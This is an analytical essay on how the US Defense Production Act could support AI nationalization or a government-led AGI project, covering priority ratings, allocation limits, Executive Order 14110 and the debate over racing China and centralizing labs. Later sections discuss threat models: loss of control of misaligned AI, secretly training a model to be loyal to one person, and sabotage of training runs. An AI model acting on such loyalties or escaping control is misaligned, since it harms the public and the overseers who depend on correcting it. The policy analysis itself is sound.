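# The Defense Production Act in scenarios of AI nationalization and government-led AGI projects

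## What the Act allows, and its first use on AI, 1950 to 2023

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA, or "the Act") is a United States law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The Act comes up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, because private companies own nearly everything an AGI project would need. A few frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose models, and those labs and their cloud suppliers control the compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run the models. The government could buy these resources or try to seize them, but the Act also lets it put its own orders first and direct how companies distribute goods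 and services, without taking ownership. Substantial state control of this kind is often called soft nationalization, to distinguish it from nationalization proper, in which the state takes ownership. In 2024 a congressional commission asked for the Act's highest priority rating for AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, as Bloomberg Law reported in *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026).

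Three of the Act's original seven titles remain. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III funds new productive capacity, and Title VII holds general provisions, including a power to demand information. Presidents have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They can do so because Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense". It added space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, protection of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009, as the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* record show. A Pentagon AGI program would easily fit this definition.

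### Title I

One sentence of the Act, in *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)), gives the president three powers. Under the priority power, he may require a company to perform contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all its other contracts. Under compelled acceptance, he may require a company to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of the work. Under the allocation power, he may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions, and to the extent he thinks necessary.

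Most of this happens through routine procurement. A 2012 executive order delegates Title I authority to six departments. Commerce covers everything except food, energy, health, civil transport and water, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI survey (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). Commerce is therefore responsible for chips, and the Department of Energy is responsible for a data center's electricity. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, under which an authorized agency makes a purchase a rated order by attaching a rating to it.

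There are two ratings, DO and DX. All DO orders rank equally and go ahead of unrated orders; DX orders go ahead of both. Each rating carries a program symbol, so a military radar set might be rated DO-A7 or DX-A7, and each rated order needs a specific delivery date. The Code of Federal Regulations gives a company fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. In a declared emergency preparedness case, the limit can fall to a few hours. The company must then use the same rating with its own suppliers, and they with theirs, so one order can reach down an entire supply chain. A buyer cannot use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it earlier than needed. A rating on a contract for AI services does not automatically cover materials for a new data center, because expanding a plant requires a rated construction project or specific permission.

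Agencies use the priority power constantly, including for software and IT services. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who described the allocation power's language as the sort "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

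Sources disagree about whether allocation has been used recently. Bullock and colleagues write that no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War, while Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. They differ partly because Bullock and colleagues rely on a government report covering 2019, and Rozenshtein treats allocation and compelled contracting together. Neither account offers a precedent for reserving most of a technology company's capacity. The government does have standards and procedures for allocation, which BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set after Congress required them.

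Bullock and colleagues point out that the word "conditions" might be read broadly enough that Commerce could, in theory, allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order other companies to work on something besides frontier models. They think this is unlikely and call it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I.

### Limits on Title I

The best-known limit, a formal finding of scarcity under Title I, applies only to controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Summaries often describe the limit more broadly. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, writes that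 a president must make the finding to invoke Title I, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the law in much the same way. Congress distinguished civilian distribution from defense production in the early 1950s, when it kept these powers for defense production and mostly withdrew them from civilian trade. President Trump made the scarcity finding in March 2020 for protective equipment and ventilators.

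So a rated order for chips needs no scarcity finding, but a scheme that rationed AI chips among all American buyers would. It is less clear whether an allocation order aimed at a single lab would need one. Such an order is probably closer to a rated order, but Congress never specified where "general distribution" begins.

Commerce's regulation at 15 C.F.R. 700.13 sets out when a company must or may reject a rated order. A company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, or one that would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted, and it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot reject a date because of conflicts with unrated orders. It may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item or perform the service.

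A supplier may also refuse an order for something it keeps only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A lab that reserves a cluster for its own training runs could rely on this. If it has rented out some of that capacity in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold in that period, whichever is greater. However, all the optional grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Bullock and colleagues note that these grounds come from the agency's rules, not the Act, so an executive order could override them.

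*The Defense Production Act of 1950*, as amended, makes willful refusal to comply with an order a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier lab, but the prospect of prison might influence its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Section 707 protects a company that complies from liability for damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from following an order, even if a court later holds the order invalid. A customer displaced by a government order therefore cannot collect damages from the lab. The same section forbids charging more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones.

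### Titles III and VII

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to build up capacity that national defense needs. Before buying, the president must determine in writing that the item is essential, that industry will not otherwise supply it in time, and that the purchase is the most cost-effective and practical remedy. Purchases to correct a single shortfall need an act of Congress if they total more than $50 million. These requirements do not apply during a national emergency or if the president determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defense.

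Dodge argues that a president could use these powers to give the government its own cloud by declaring advanced AI chips essential, waiving the $50 million limit and paying from the Defense Production Act Fund. The legal case is reasonable, but the Fund is small. Congress appropriated $588 million to it in fiscal 2024, enough, by Dodge's account, to buy thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, but frontier labs use far more. Congress could appropriate more. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, though the biggest items that the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, critical materials and munitions. Title III also lets the government install equipment it owns inside privately owned industrial facilities, so it could presumably place its own chips in a company's data center. Title I gives the government no such ownership of the resources it covers.

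Several provisions of Title VII matter to AI. Section 705 lets the president obtain information by regulation or subpoena, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Section 721 covers foreign takeovers. A centralized project (a single government-led effort that absorbs or directs the leading labs) might rely most on Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements, because rival companies that pooled their research would otherwise risk antitrust suits.

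Such an agreement starts with a finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The president or a Senate-confirmed delegate then brings the companies together, normally after at least seven days' public notice, with the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission represented and a full transcript kept. The agreement takes effect only when the official in charge certifies that it is necessary and the attorney general finds in writing that no option less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. It lapses after five years unless officials renew it. Joining is voluntary, and participants get a defense against state and federal antitrust claims for what they do within the agreement's terms, so long as the government actively supervises. They also get a defense against breach-of-contract claims when emergency action under the agreement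 was the main cause of the breach. Bullock and colleagues suggest that labs could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, run joint safety research, or agree to pause or pace their largest training runs.

The Act's personnel powers are weaker. Section 710 allows a reserve of industry executives who would take government posts in a defense emergency, but the reserve has no active units, and Bullock and colleagues report that it has been considered something of a failure since the Cold War. Section 703 lets agencies hire outside the competitive civil service, but it caps pay at an old civil-service grade, which is too low to attract many AI researchers.

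### Compute, weights and staff

Compute fits comfortably within the Act's definitions. "Materials" include articles, components, products and items of supply, which covers chips. "Facilities" include buildings and services related to their use, which covers data centers. "Services" include any effort needed to develop, produce or use an industrial resource, as well as work for other national defense programs, so renting out computing time qualifies. Dodge adds that Congress mentioned "cyber-based" systems when it brought critical infrastructure into the Act in 2003.

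Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to classify. Whoever holds them can run the model. The Act's definitions mention neither software nor models. A government lawyer might call weights a product, or "technical information" ancillary to the use of chips, though it is odd to treat the model as an accessory to the hardware. The president could designate frontier AI a critical technology, but the Act defines a "critical technology item" as a kind of material, so the designation would not settle whether weights are a material. Access to a model over the internet is plainly a service, and labs already sell it, but most have never offered anyone a copy of the weights. The arguments over Claude in 2026 began from differences like these.

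The Act gives the government little power over a lab's staff. The priority and acceptance powers exclude "contracts of employment", and Commerce's rules repeat the exclusion for services that companies obtain through rated orders. The allocation clause has no such exception, and the phrase "any effort" is broad. But nothing in the Act stops an engineer from resigning, so the government could require a lab to perform a contract that it no longer has the staff to perform.

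### Why the Act is not a seizure law

Title II of the original Act let the president requisition private property that he deemed necessary for national defense, as Schadlow recounts in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. In July 1951, Congress added a power to condemn property. It let Title II expire on June 30, 1953, and formally repealed it in 2009.

In April 1952, while Title II was still in force, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, where a strike was about to start. The government considered the Title II procedure too cumbersome for the crisis, and Truman relied instead on his inherent powers as president and commander in chief. That June, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the order needed authority from a statute or from the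 Constitution and had neither. In a concurrence that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when a president acts against the will of Congress.

A president who seized a frontier lab today would have a weaker legal basis under this Act than Truman had, because Congress has since withdrawn the requisition power that Truman did not use. The Selective Service Act of 1948, a separate statute with its own conditions, still allows the government to seize plants whose owners refuse certain orders for military articles.

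### An invented example

Suppose a lab owns 100,000 chips and rents out time on them. Customers have unrated contracts for 90,000 of the chips, and the other 10,000 are available.

The Pentagon places a DO-rated order for the use of 40,000 chips. The lab supplies its 10,000 free chips and takes 30,000 from its customers, who keep 60,000. A DX rating would change the outcome only if some customers already held rated orders. If 70,000 of the customers' 90,000 chips were serving other DO orders, the lab could supply only 30,000 to a new DO order, the 10,000 free chips and the 20,000 on unrated contracts, and would have to offer a later date for the full 40,000. A DX order would get all 40,000 on time by taking 10,000 chips from the other DO orders.

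Suppose instead that Commerce issues an allocation order reserving 70,000 chips for a state project and leaving 30,000 for everyone else. *Types of allocation orders*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), describes a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity in anticipation of rated orders, and a directive, which requires it to take or refrain from certain actions. According to the eCFR, Commerce would have to give specific start and end dates.

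| | Rated order for 40,000 | Allocation order for 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The lab | The lab |
| Who pays | The government, at the lab's usual price | The government, once it places orders against the reserve; the Act sets no fee for chips standing idle in the meantime |
| Who decides | The government decides what to buy; the lab decides which unrated customers give way | The government decides how much to reserve, for whom and until when; the lab decides who gets the remaining 30,000 |
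| What customers lose | 30,000 of 90,000 | 60,000 of 90,000 |

The allocation order would burden a lab much more, and a lab with tens of thousands of idle chips would probably sue for compensation. But neither order transfers title to any chips. The lab keeps its board, profits, employees and model weights, and its shareholders keep their shares. The government temporarily gains the use of 40,000 or 70,000 chips. To train a frontier model on them, it would still need to obtain researchers, data and methods by contract or persuasion.

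### Executive Order 14110

President Biden was the first president to use the Act on frontier AI developers, and he did not use Title I. His Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly the largest general-purpose models with possible military or other dangerous uses. Companies had to report on their training runs and the security around them, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The order did not name the provision it relied on, but its wording follows section 705, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the exercise as a survey under the Act. The department had begun requiring reports by late January 2024 but had published no details of the requirements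 by that July.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups objected that the Act concerns production and gives no power to restrict it, and that AI presented no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues find both arguments weak because Section 705 requires no emergency and safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as any other step. A 2018 survey of the suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 aircraft had already included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security spending.

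They take the historical objection more seriously. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, the last of them on AI in 1994, but this order required reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. President George H.W. Bush had said in 1992 that even collecting ordinary industrial data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual the 2023 order was.

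No court settled the point. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left Section 705 unchanged. Rozenshtein thinks the episode will still make it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

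## Proposals for a government AGI project, 2024 and 2025

President Biden's reporting order left frontier AI in private hands, but in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that this would change. *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 165-page series *Situational Awareness*, forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for "The Project"

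Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would follow soon after, because AI systems would take over AI research.
2. Superintelligence would be a decisive military technology. A lead of a few months might settle a conflict, and by the early 2030s the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete.
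3. Private labs cannot protect their work from foreign spies. China could copy both the methods and the model weights, and probably no company could stop Chinese intelligence if it made the theft its top priority.
4. A chief executive should not command a weapon like this alone, and commercial competition would push labs to race when they most needed to slow down for safety.
5. Officials will come to see all this, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

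He concludes that the national security state will take charge of AGI development in one form or another.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to require a government project. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation, also found severe security weaknesses, but a government takeover would not fix some of them. American data centers depend on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise, and a state project that bought the same hardware would have the same problem.

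Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". His prediction doesn't depend on his full argument, because officials who believe that superintelligence is a decisive weapon will probably act on that belief whether or not they are right. But he also recommends the project, calling it the only sane option, and wants the government to start a couple of years before the crisis so that it has time to secure the labs and merge them. This recommendation is sound only if the labs are as insecure and unfit as he thinks and the government would do better. He admits he is not confident that it would, but he argues that courts, elections and a military that refuses illegal orders have restrained state power for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in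 November 2023 and took him back within days.

His prediction relies on two historical cases. In early 2020, American officials played down Covid for weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. The government was slower to pursue the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Both cases are decent evidence that a slow government can move suddenly once it accepts a threat, but weaker evidence about what form its response will take. During the pandemic, for example, the government spent enormous sums without taking over the drug companies.

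Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. In December 2026, near the start of the period he gives for the project, the leading labs were still separate companies.

Aschenbrenner is fairly flexible about the legal form. He thinks literal nationalization might happen, with researchers working for the military, but he expects "a more suave orchestration". The Pentagon might deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might set up a joint venture through defense contracts. Labs might "voluntarily" agree to merge, much as they "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. In each version, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and Congress pays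 for a trillion-dollar cluster. He notes that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that build parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one. Civilian uses would return to the market later, as Boeing's work on military bombers led to the 707 airliner.

The essay never mentions the Defense Production Act, but the government could use it for parts of the plan. A priority rating would require suppliers to fill the project's orders first, and rival labs could pool their research under a voluntary agreement. The quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest some pressure, which the government could apply by threatening to compel a lab to accept a contract. But it could not use the Act to merge companies or to order researchers to the secure site.

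### The Commission's recommendation

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, took up the idea in its annual report, published on November 19, 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This demanding definition is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

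The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that Congress direct the defense secretary to give items in the AI ecosystem a DX rating, the highest priority rating under the Act.

The Commission offered little evidence for its proposal. It cited China's ambitions in AI and the Manhattan Project as a model, but it did not show that Beijing had a crash program for AGI or give a specific plan for investing the money. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also has an obvious flaw, because the government had no commercial atomic bomb industry to work with or displace in 1941, whereas by 2024 private investors were already funding several companies that were competing to build AGI.

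A DX rating would have helped most with shortages of equipment. If a manufacturer had a two-year queue for the transformers that connect data centers to the grid, a DX order would go to the front. The same would apply to servers and cooling equipment. This could save a project months.

A DX rating would not have increased the supply of transformers, so other buyers would have waited longer. It would also have had little direct force abroad. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where American ratings do not bind it. The breadth of the proposal would have weakened the rating further, because DX orders do not take priority over one another. If most purchases in the AI industry carried the rating, the labs would compete with one another much as before, while ordinary defense orders fell behind. Ratings also apply only to particular orders for approved programs, so a lab could not use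 one to buy chips for its commercial chatbot just because chips were part of the AI ecosystem.

The Commission's proposal, which was compared to the Manhattan Project, was for a very large procurement program whose orders would take priority over others. The executive branch could have granted the DX ratings without a new law, but the contracting authority and funding required Congress. Neither the ratings nor the contracting authority would have given the government any model weights, merged the labs, or stopped a company from training its own models.

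The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission could only recommend the long-term contracts to Congress, not enact them. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* described the contracts accurately, but its headline presented the recommendation as a decision by Congress. Axios, which interviewed the Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, reported in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the Commission was still trying to persuade lawmakers in February 2025.

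### Giving the Act a larger part

Other writers imagined the government doing much more than having its orders filled first. In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that Aschenbrenner's single project was unlikely because the labs were too valuable and too closely tied to trillion-dollar companies, and because policymakers would fear losing the American lead if they removed competition. Cheng and Katzke expected soft nationalization instead, with the government adding controls one at a time as its security concerns grew. They listed thirteen groups of possible controls, from reporting requirements and compute limits to seats on company boards and a full buyout.

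In one of their hypothetical scenarios, set in 2029, the United States learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms. The government makes labs devote substantial resources to military AI, requires security clearances for key researchers, puts representatives on the labs' boards and demands permits to use the newest chips.

The Act would cover these measures unevenly. The government could compel labs to accept contracts for the military work, provided the contracts were for things the labs were able to do. The chip permits would require the allocation power and the broad reading of its word "conditions" that Bullock and colleagues consider unlikely. Title I does not provide for board seats, so the government would have to buy shares, get the company's agreement or pass a new law to obtain them.

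Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the Act a more dramatic role in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month fictional forecast of a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. At first the Act is used only for procurement. A footnote gives the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain a DX rating, though Kokotajlo and colleagues say they chose this arrangement for concreteness and are not confident in it. In February 2027 the president postpones nationalization after advisers from the tech industry warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

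By August, AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House plans to use the Act to "take trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain" if the American lead is in danger. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. American companies hold 70% in the story, so OpenBrain's domestic rivals have 50%, and the government would take three-fifths of their compute.

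Only the allocation power could plausibly let the government transfer the rivals' data centers to OpenBrain, and it does not clearly authorize that. The government might order the rivals to reserve computing capacity for defense work and hire OpenBrain to use that capacity, but the rivals would still own their data centers. To give the data centers to a competitor, the government would need something like the Act's lapsed requisition power. An order that diverted three-fifths of the other companies' compute might also be broad enough to require a scarcity finding.

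OpenBrain could buy some of the compute without a special allocation order. Its Pentagon contract has a DX rating, which it would have to use when buying from suppliers, and a rival with a cloud business could be a supplier. But OpenBrain could buy only what the government contract required, and a rival that had kept its chips entirely for its own use could refuse unless the Commerce Department overruled it.

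Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win their cooperation by bringing them into the project. That would probably work better than the Act, but it would be a negotiated agreement rather than a legal order.

In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the president does use the Act, effectively shutting down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and making them "sell most of their compute to OpenBrain", a line a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. This goes further than the August plan needed to. A rated order can make a company sell what it normally supplies, but a lab's own data centers are its plant, and Title I contains no general power to force their sale. The government gains its control over OpenBrain without the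 Act, by expanding its contract with the company in October 2027 to get seats on a joint management committee.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers using the Act to prevent anyone outside a centralized project from training frontier models. She takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise, and she sketches the legal route in a footnote. The president would compel companies to accept contracts for the project and would control the distribution of the computing resources it needed. If the project absorbed nearly all the suitable compute, this would amount to a de facto ban on private frontier training, though the companies' ownership would not change.

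The footnote seems to conflate the allocation power with the clause on general distribution in the civilian market, but only the latter requires a scarcity finding. The distinction matters for this plan because the more completely the project monopolized the chips, the harder it would be for government lawyers to argue that the president did not need the finding. They would also have to say what the project needed the chips for. An order that gives a defense program the compute it will use is within the ordinary purpose of the Act, but an order that ties up compute so that others cannot train is much harder to defend. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading appears to allow such measures, but calls their feasibility contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

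### What a project could buy

None of these legal routes provides funding. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a national project could speed up the growth of compute by about two years. The estimate is based on the relative spending of the original Manhattan Project, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so it assumes that Congress would be willing to spend on a wartime scale.

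Two years is a large gain in a race that people measure in months, but it is a gain in compute. AGI would arrive two years sooner only if compute were the main constraint. A project that pooled the country's chips but lost many of its best researchers might end up behind.

A government AGI project would cost far more than has ever been available for AI under the Act. The fictional OpenBrain's early network of data centers has the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, has cost $100 billion and draws two gigawatts of electricity. The Defense Production Act Fund's $588 million for fiscal 2024 would cover about 0.6% of that cost. A DX rating could bring the equipment sooner, but Congress would still have to fund the rest, or the companies would have to keep paying and the government would have correspondingly less say.

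### The Genesis Mission

Berg and Ho note that in the first half of 2025 the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb program from which its national laboratories grew. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and put the department in charge of it. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, using the laboratories' supercomputers and the government's large scientific datasets.

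The Genesis Mission is much narrower than the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted a race to AGI, in which the defense secretary would secure priority for the effort and Congress would fund long contracts with the leading labs. The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific problems and leaves the race to the companies. An executive order also cannot appropriate money, so it could not have created the funding the Commission asked for.

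The department has found partners by agreement. In 2026 Reflection, an American company that builds open models, agreed to supply models for the department's 17 national laboratories, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The department can customize the models with its own data, and Reflection can use the department's compute for the mission's research projects. Reflection said it chose open models because scientists need full access to a model to understand and adapt it. The government thus negotiated a kind of access to these models that it might struggle to compel under the Act. The companies with the most capable models had not offered the same terms.

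## The argument over centralizing AGI development, 2024 to 2026

The Genesis Mission left the leading labs separate. By the time it began, researchers had been arguing for more than a year about whether the government should combine them. The first objections to Aschenbrenner's project concerned the race with China. Later critics asked who would control a single project, whether researchers would work for it, and who should own the labs.

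### Racing with China

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a secure lead. If Chinese spies cannot copy American work, a project that is months ahead can spend some of those months on safety and still finish first.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the two premises of this argument but argue that they count against a race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first.

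On these premises, an American project would risk provoking a war. A superintelligence that could defeat China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's existence, so China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the project might avoid this and find problems with each. If China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, there would be no race to win. Secrecy is implausible for something that needs enormous data centers. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security would also give a rival more reason to bomb the project, because it could not steal the technology instead.

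The premises also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. But they argue that rapid progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and that only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would catch up with or disrupt a slower project. Whoever controlled the system would also have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

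Supporters of a race often reply that China will race whatever the United States does. This treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of the other's choice. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, two states that hold back get 10 points each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two numbers, but their text makes the intended ranking clear.)

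Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%), so even fairly poor verification would be enough to sustain a treaty.

This result depends heavily on the scores. A state that puts survival first would surely rate being at a rival's mercy far below zero. If that outcome scores −100, the threshold rises to about 93%. If a mutual race is nearly as bad as losing one, and scores −90, the threshold falls to 56%. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about how much worse it is to lose a race than to take part in one, which the game theory cannot settle. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States would race because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but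 a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back.

They are optimistic about verification because training a superintelligence would probably require data centers visible from satellites. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists algorithmic progress and the spread of hardware among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all. A treaty may therefore become harder to verify the longer governments wait.

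Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. They expect an American Manhattan Project to use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, and they argue that it would fail:

1. China would feel threatened whether the United States controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.
2. China could easily find the compound by satellite. It could then spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power and cooling systems, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it.
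3. Burying the data centers would make them take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.
4. Any state that makes an open bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. Using the Defense Production Act would probably make a project even more visible to rivals, because the Act's rated orders would reach so many suppliers.

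The best reply is that this form of deterrence may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that it requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to remove that weakness. If it succeeded, the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain the United States, so China would have a strong incentive to strike while it still could. The fighting might also spread beyond data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

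The risk of sabotage is a stronger argument against racing than against centralization. China would have much the same reason to sabotage a private lab close to superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe existing corporate efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects". A government project differs mainly in having an openly hostile purpose and more of the targets in one place.

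### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, concludes that merging the Western projects is "probably net bad", but that no one should be very confident either way.

A merger would end most racing among American companies. But regulation could also reduce that racing, and competition has some safety benefits, since labs examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to slow down later. However, a larger bureaucracy might waste some of the gain, and China might centralize in response, in which case Berg and Ho's estimate of a two-year gain in compute would overstate the increase in the American lead over China. A government that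 had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

It is also uncertain whether centralization would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs, though they say they are not experts on this. Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone requires a government project depends on the government being unable to secure several labs.

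Their deciding concern is concentration of power, because a single project would make a coup easier. With no rival labs, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct or to discover that someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to him. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would be weaker relative to it. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several labs could be.

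They suggest safeguards such as limiting the project to the initial training of models and safety testing, and letting private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best. But they have seen no plan that looks robust enough, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances. The Defense Production Act lets the government obtain computing services, but it has no rules on who may direct a superintelligence or when its managers must share it. Congress would have to write those rules separately.

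Barnett and Scher give the strongest argument for centralizing. They argue that the government could more easily slow or halt development if there were only one developer, and that the centralized project could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt abroad. They cite Title I as one legal route for bringing other American labs into a project. They disagree with Forethought partly about the size of the risks. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, while Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Someone who accepts the higher estimate should care more about being able to stop development and less about the risk of a coup.

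Even so, Barnett and Scher reject a national project. They rate its risk of misuse by outsiders as low, but its risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Centralization makes more sense as preparation for a halt than as a way to win, because their argument for having fewer developers only works if the people in charge are willing to stop. The Commission wanted a program "dedicated to racing", whose leaders would presumably be among the last to do so.

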